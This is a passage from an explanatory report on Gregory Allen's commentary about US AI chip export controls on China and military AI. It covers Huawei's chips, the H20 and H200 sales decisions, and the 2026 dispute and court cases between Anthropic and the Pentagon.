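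Allen concluded that Huawei would have millions of Ascend chips within a year or two, but that they would be much less useful than the same number of Nvidia chips. DeepSeek reportedly found that Huawei's Ascend 910C delivered about 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100 at inference (running a finished model) and was unattractive for training. Huawei's software was also far behind CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Allen worried that DeepSeek could help Huawei catch up, because DeepSeek's engineers had shown that they could program Nvidia chips at a level below CUDA. According to his sources, DeepSeek thought catching up would take years.

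### The H20 and H200 decisions

After the October 2023 update banned the H800, Nvidia designed the H20, a chip well suited to inference, to stay within the new limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration required licenses for the H20, with a presumption of denial, but it reversed that policy in the summer. Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from AI chip sales to China in return for licenses, according to Iowa Public Radio's *AI companies are selling microchips to China. National security experts are concerned* (2025).

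Allen questioned the sales that August on CSIS's podcast. He said that if the United States was in a race, it had to ask when it wanted American companies to help China, and that the best Chinese AI companies all said "buying H20s would help". The remarks appear in Export Compliance Daily's *Export Controls Have Helped Nvidia Stay Ahead of Chinese, Researcher Says* (2025). He also argued that without US restrictions on Huawei, the company would be a much greater threat to Nvidia. The early launch of the Ascend 910 makes this plausible.

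On December 8, 2025, Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to vetted Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US Treasury (Kuo, 2025, *Paul Triolo on Nvidia H200s, Chinese EUV Breakthroughs*). Six days earlier, Allen had told the Senate subcommittee that without the chip controls China might well have built the first cluster of a million AI chips. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations media briefing called the H200 six times better than the best chip available to China.

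The announcement did not lead to immediate sales. Beijing blocked H200 imports, a decision Allen discussed in *The Future of Nvidia's H200 in China* on CSIS's podcast. By late February 2026 the US government had still not approved any exports. Tang and Tran (2026) judged in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that H200s would ease China's chip shortage in the short term, but that the policy did not appear to be weakening China's drive to replace American chips. Allen also expected China to pursue self-sufficiency whatever the United States sold it.

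In 2026, a disclosure revealed that the US government had not policed chip sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, another gap in the controls. Allen had written in March 2025 that such subsidiaries could not legally buy H100s. He discussed the disclosure on his own podcast in June 2026, but he is not known to have commented on it as a guest on other podcasts. That month, Chris McGuire, a former technology official on Joe Biden's National Security Council, was the guest on *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), which was promoted with a quoted complaint about chips reaching China through "loopholes the administration created".

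### Triolo's and Thompson's objections

Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant and former US government official, thinks the export controls have done more harm than good. His *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework* takes its title from the Biden administration's promise to protect a few critical technologies very strictly. He argues that the "yard" of protected technologies grew to cover entire supply chains and that the government never weighed the costs and benefits of the 2022 rules. Chinese labs keep releasing better models, though defenders of the rules say the restrictions slowed Chinese AI. American toolmakers lost revenue that pays for research, and Chinese toolmakers improved enough to compete abroad.

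Triolo also blames the controls for China's retaliation. In April 2025 Beijing began requiring export licenses for seven rare earth elements and the magnets made from them, which American missile guidance systems need. He would keep export controls but narrow them and update their technical limits regularly. He describes one option, a sliding scale that would keep the most advanced chips restricted while letting American companies sell somewhat older ones. He told Kuo that the H200 would help some Chinese developers keep using American technology without giving China a strategic advantage in AI. ITIF's *Backfire* (2025) goes further on Huawei, calling it more innovative than it was before the United States tried to cut off its supply chain.

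In his Senate testimony, Allen granted that the controls had made China want self-sufficiency more, but he denied that this necessarily meant China would achieve it faster. The equity research firm Bernstein Research had analyzed China's progress in different parts of the chip industry, and Allen cited its analysis as evidence that market and technical complexity predicted progress better than export controls did. He asked the senators to imagine that the United States sold China unlimited nuclear submarines. He said China would buy them, copy the technology and keep funding its own shipyards, so the extra revenue would not preserve the American lead.

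The comparison is strongest for chipmaking machines, which Chinese engineers can take apart and copy. It is weaker for finished chips, because a Chinese company cannot make a copy of an H200 without an advanced enough factory. It has no bearing on Triolo's point about rare earths.

In "AI Promise and Chip Precariousness" (February 2025), Thompson proposed loosening the limits on chips and tightening those on chipmaking equipment. He called the chip situation "very precarious" in his summary of the article. TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026), a summary of a later interview, reports his concern that if China cannot buy the chips TSMC makes, it might find it rational to disable TSMC rather than accept permanent inferiority in AI. Allen agrees with Thompson about equipment, and told the Senate that those controls were the most important of all. But he also considers computing power America's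 largest single advantage over China, and Thompson's plan would give up some of that advantage.

### China's shortage of computing power

McGuire's estimates suggest that the advantage is very large. In CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, he made the deliberately generous assumption that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. He calculated that their total computing power would equal only about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia would make more chips and much better ones. Even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's total. If measured from 2025, that increase would mean 80 million chips, 20 times his assumption for 2027, and would raise the 2% to about 40%.

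The research group Epoch AI found an even wider gap in 2026 by looking at memory. It estimated that Nvidia had 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei, a ratio it expected to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grew. It expected Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times over the same period. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's computing output in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

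These figures support Allen's view that China was short of computing power and make his March 2025 forecast for Huawei look high. McGuire's figure of 800,000 chips for 2025 was already double the highest public estimate. Allen calculated how many dies SMIC could produce, but he warned that he did not know how much memory Huawei had for them. If memory was the tighter limit, the December 2024 ban may have constrained Huawei more than he expected, despite the months of stockpiling before it.

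Allen's dispute with Triolo, who judges the export controls by the quality of Chinese models, remains unsettled. Allen answers that a company also needs chips to serve its users and to run more computation for each answer, so a Chinese lab can match the quality of an American model and still be unable to offer its own as widely.

The shortage raises both the possible harm and the possible benefit of Thompson's proposal. McGuire estimated that selling China 3 million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce for itself until at least 2028 or 2029. But greater dependence on foreign chips gives China more to lose from TSMC's destruction if it can buy those chips, and less if it cannot.

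## What he said about military AI and the Anthropic dispute

Allen's earliest guest appearances were about military AI. His own words on the subject come mainly from quotations in the notes to an October 2022 episode and from a March 2026 closing statement that the host of another show read aloud.

### From data analysis to autonomous weapons

CNAS's one-sentence description of its 2017 episode gives none of Allen's conclusions. The a16z episode with Lemmon and Tseng started from the premise that soldiers increasingly fight in cities, where they struggle to tell combatants from civilians. The guests discussed whether autonomous technology could protect troops and help people make better decisions there, which is a much milder use of AI than a weapon that picks its own targets.

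Allen compared American and Chinese military AI in the October 2022 crossover episode with Lofgren and Schneider. According to Acquisition Talk's notes, he argued that commercial technology had grown more powerful for decades while the defense industry became isolated from it. He also argued that machine learning offered military power at a much lower cost, so states and armed groups could now acquire abilities that only the United States used to have.

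He took his examples from Ukraine, where commercial satellite companies were using machine learning to classify images, a job that once took large numbers of analysts. Ukraine was also using commercial language software to transcribe and sort unencrypted communications, which got useful information to the right people in time for a strike. In both cases the software sped up the analysis before an attack, and people still chose the target.

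Allen started from the Chinese government's 2017 plan to match the best in the world at AI, then lead, and by 2030 dominate. He thought China had already reached the first goal. One imperfect sign was its growing share of highly cited research papers. He was more worried that many of these papers had leading foreign researchers as co-authors, which suggested that China was acquiring technology through them.

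Allen was skeptical of the popular idea that China's huge datasets give it a military advantage, since a collection of Chinese faces "doesn't necessarily help you build a missile guidance system". But he thought large datasets also reflected a large AI industry, which the Chinese government had worked hard to exploit. So he was mostly comparing the two countries' industries and priorities. The notes contain no example of an AI system that the Chinese military was using.

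Allen also pointed out that China's foreign ministry and military differed over lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human involvement. The ministry said it would support a ban on using them, but the People's Liberation Army did not support a ban on developing them. A country could hold both positions by promising not to use such weapons while still building them, which would let it break the promise quickly.

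Allen said these systems were a low priority in the United States, despite all the talk about them. Lofgren asked whether the country could field them in large numbers in the 2020s, the period he considered most dangerous with China. Allen's job at the Pentagon had been to push for speed, but here he urged caution. He said a bad film recommendation from Netflix does little harm, but the stakes would be far higher if machine learning ran a nuclear submarine's reactor, an example he stressed was hypothetical.

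Lofgren objected that Allen had considered only the consequences of failure, when autonomous systems might decide a war. The military of the 1940s and 1950s let test pilots such as Chuck Yeager take enormous risks. Lofgren's notes end there and leave out Allen's reply. The objection is fair, because a commander has to weigh the risk of a new weapon against the risk of fighting without it. But test pilots knowingly risked their own lives, while a faulty autonomous weapon could kill civilians who had not accepted the risk.

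Stratechery's index page *Defense* describes Allen's 2024 interview on defense reform as being about technology's role in overhauling "a very dysfunctional process". The phrase may be Thompson's, though it fits Allen's earlier complaint about the defense industry's isolation.

At the FAR.AI fireside chat in February 2025, a recorded event rather than a podcast, Allen described how military AI had moved from computer vision and speech recognition to autonomous weapons. He expected AI to transform military capabilities quickly. He also discussed its place in military networks and on future battlefields, and how hard it would be to use ethically. The published summary includes no prediction specific enough to test.

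In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, a *ChinaTalk* episode, Michael Horowitz explained to Schneider how weapons can use image recognition. Horowitz is a professor at the University of Pennsylvania who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the department's policy on autonomous weapons. Engineers can train an image classifier to recognize Russian tanks and install it on a loitering munition, a drone that circles an area looking for something to hit. The drone checks images until it finds a tank, then attacks. Some Ukrainian drones already do part of this. They can continue to the target by themselves if Russian jamming cuts the link to the pilot in the last kilometer.

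### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, to run on the US government's classified networks, according to Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision...*. The company loosened its usual terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for "lethal autonomous warfare".

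In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him until February 27 to accept the new terms, and Anthropic refused on February 26.

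Amodei gave his reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*. He wrote that AI can combine scattered, harmless-looking data into a full picture of anyone's life, and can do this for a whole population. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense, but objected that current AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but it had not accepted.

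On February 27, within a few hours, Donald Trump called for the federal government to remove Anthropic's services, Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk, and OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei publicly apologizes for leaked internal memo criticizing Pentagon* (2026) also covers the angry internal message Amodei wrote that day, for which he later apologized. The government normally reserves the supply chain label for companies linked to foreign adversaries. Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

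### Allen's defense of Amodei

Thompson published his interview with Allen on March 5. In Sharp and Thompson's weekly newsletter, Sharp wrote that it covered how AI is like and unlike nuclear weapons, the military's use of autonomous weapons, and how contracting with the Pentagon works. He praised Allen's insight into contracting, particularly Anthropic's process, but did not report Allen's conclusions, such as whether the nuclear comparison holds or whether Anthropic's contract limits were unusual.

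Allen was much clearer that the government should not demonize Amodei. The next day, a host of the daily technology show TBPN read out Allen's closing statement in *GPT-5.4 Reviews, Oil Spikes, Anthropic's TGIF* (2026). Allen said that Amodei, a former Google employee who probably sympathized with the political left, had turned people who distrusted the national security establishment into enthusiastic supporters of the military. He joked that five years earlier thousands of Anthropic's employees had probably been talking about pacifism and veganism. "What a gift," he said of Amodei. He called the change "so much progress" and said "Don't take us backwards," warning that demonizing Amodei would damage relations between Silicon Valley and the national security community.

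TBPN Digest attributes two further points to Allen that are not in the passage the host read. The first is a contrast with Project Maven, a Pentagon project that caused a revolt among Google's employees. The host made that comparison himself. The second is a warning against punishing Amodei over the leaked message. Allen's warning in the passage was broader and did not mention the leak.

Allen also said that Amodei had won his community's support for "literally developing autonomous weapons", which Allen distinguished from using them without human oversight. He had made a similar distinction when discussing China in 2022. Allen probably overstated Anthropic's position, because Amodei's statement mentions only an offer of joint research. But the offer supports Allen's main point that Anthropic was not opposed to military work, or even to autonomous weapons in principle.

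### Thompson's argument for government control

Thompson was much more critical of Anthropic. In his essay "Anthropic and Alignment", he accepted that the company's concerns were legitimate but called its position intolerable. In a passage quoted by Gruber (2026), a technology blogger who hosts a podcast with him, Thompson wrote that Anthropic could accept "a subservient position" and leave decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the president. Otherwise, he wrote, the government would either destroy the company or remove Amodei.

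Thompson's argument starts from Amodei's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons. As Wiblin, a podcast host who disagrees with Thompson, restates it, if AI is that powerful, a company that builds it is creating a power base that could rival the US military. No government could be expected to tolerate that. According to TBPN Digest, Thompson also objected that Anthropic's refusal set a precedent for private executives, rather than democratic processes, to control a potential source of national power.

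Gruber replied that Congress had played no part in the dispute. It had not passed a law requiring AI companies to accept every lawful use, so Anthropic was resisting a demand from the executive branch. That weakens the democratic argument, but it does not rebut Thompson's prediction about how a government behaves when it feels threatened. Wiblin's answer to critics who called Anthropic's supporters hypocritical also applies here. He argued that people can care about a fair process and still judge the outcome it would produce.

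Allen's closing statement does not directly contradict Thompson, because Allen did not claim that a company should have the final say over military AI. Thompson also wanted a compromise, and wrote that Anthropic's fast-growing revenue made one more important. But Thompson worried about a company with power the state could not control, while Allen worried that the government would lose the goodwill of engineers, which it cannot obtain by changing a contract.

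### Horowitz on the Pentagon's rules

Horowitz thought the dispute was needless. The Pentagon was not using large language models, the type of AI behind Claude, to power autonomous weapons and, as far as he knew, was not asking Anthropic to build such weapons. He agreed with Anthropic that the models were not ready for that use, but he criticized the company for using the phrase "fully autonomous weapons" because nobody knew exactly what it covered.

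Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon more narrowly, as one that can select and engage targets without human intervention after someone activates it. About 40 militaries have used such weapons since the early 1980s. One is the Phalanx, a ship's gun that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically when there are too many for its operator to handle. Horowitz also described a radar-hunting missile that finds its target after launch without further supervision and cannot tell whether the radar is on the roof of a school.

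The directive sets out how the Pentagon develops and fields these weapons. Separate rules on the use of force, tied to US obligations under international humanitarian law, make people responsible for each attack. Commanders must distinguish civilians from combatants and keep expected civilian harm proportionate. These duties apply to a bow and arrow as much as to a drone, so Horowitz thinks a human remains accountable even if the weapon chooses the target.

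Schneider asked how much such rules would matter under a defense secretary who told commanders to kill everyone on a boat. Horowitz answered that this concern was about whether the Pentagon obeys the law, and that it was a reason to refuse all business with the Pentagon, not just work on autonomous weapons. His answer is consistent, but it leaves a company to choose between accepting all Pentagon work and refusing all of it. Anthropic was trying to keep working with the Pentagon while ruling out the two uses it considered most dangerous.

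Horowitz saw a technical basis for compromise. An autonomous weapon has to work when jamming cuts its communications, so it cannot depend on a model that runs only in a distant data center. Anthropic could have offered Claude through the cloud for planning and logistics and kept it out of the weapons themselves. Schneider suspected that surveillance was the harder issue, because the two sides could have agreed on vague wording about weapons. Horowitz considered AI surveillance a legitimate worry, though more from other agencies than from the Pentagon.

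Allen was more concerned about senior leaders' use of AI than about drones. Software such as the Maven Smart System already combines intelligence for commanders and may recommend increasingly specific actions. People tend to trust algorithms more than they should, a problem known as automation bias. The training and procedures for troops in the field do not necessarily apply to their leaders. A limit on autonomous weapons would not address this problem, because a person still gives the order.

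Horowitz agreed with Allen on how the government should respond. He told the Big Technology Podcast that crushing one of the world's most innovative companies and "salting the earth" would be bad for American innovation.

### The court cases and Allen's warning

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws against it. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on March 26. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reports that on April 8 the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to suspend the designation made under the other law while it considered the case.

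Lin ruled for Anthropic again in August, writing that the government could not "impose sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). But Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the Washington case was still open. On September 3, Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael announced that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

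The D.C. Circuit upheld the remaining designation by two votes to one on September 25. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk. In October, 17 former officials, including former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, asked the full court to rehear the case. They argued that the security finding was a pretext because the Pentagon had announced the penalty on social media before it produced a formal justification. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

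Allen had warned of damage to relations between Silicon Valley and the national security community, and Anthropic's own relationship with the Pentagon was severely damaged. By September, the Pentagon had moved 90% of its classified AI workload away from the company, the Pentagon's chief technology officer confirmed in Constantin (2026), *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*.

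There is less evidence of the wider harm he feared. OpenAI was willing to make a deal on the day of the designation, and the Pentagon could move most of its classified work elsewhere within months. Anthropic did not turn against military work either, and said after the August ruling that it still wanted to work with the government on national security. But that is the company's public position, and Allen was talking about its employees' enthusiasm. The former officials shared his concern about other companies and warned that the appeals court's decision would "threaten all defense contractors".

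Thompson was right that the government would not accept Anthropic's terms, but neither of his two outcomes had happened by late October. Anthropic had not given in, and the government had not destroyed it or removed Amodei. The Pentagon had mostly replaced Claude, and Anthropic could afford to keep fighting because its business did not depend on military contracts.
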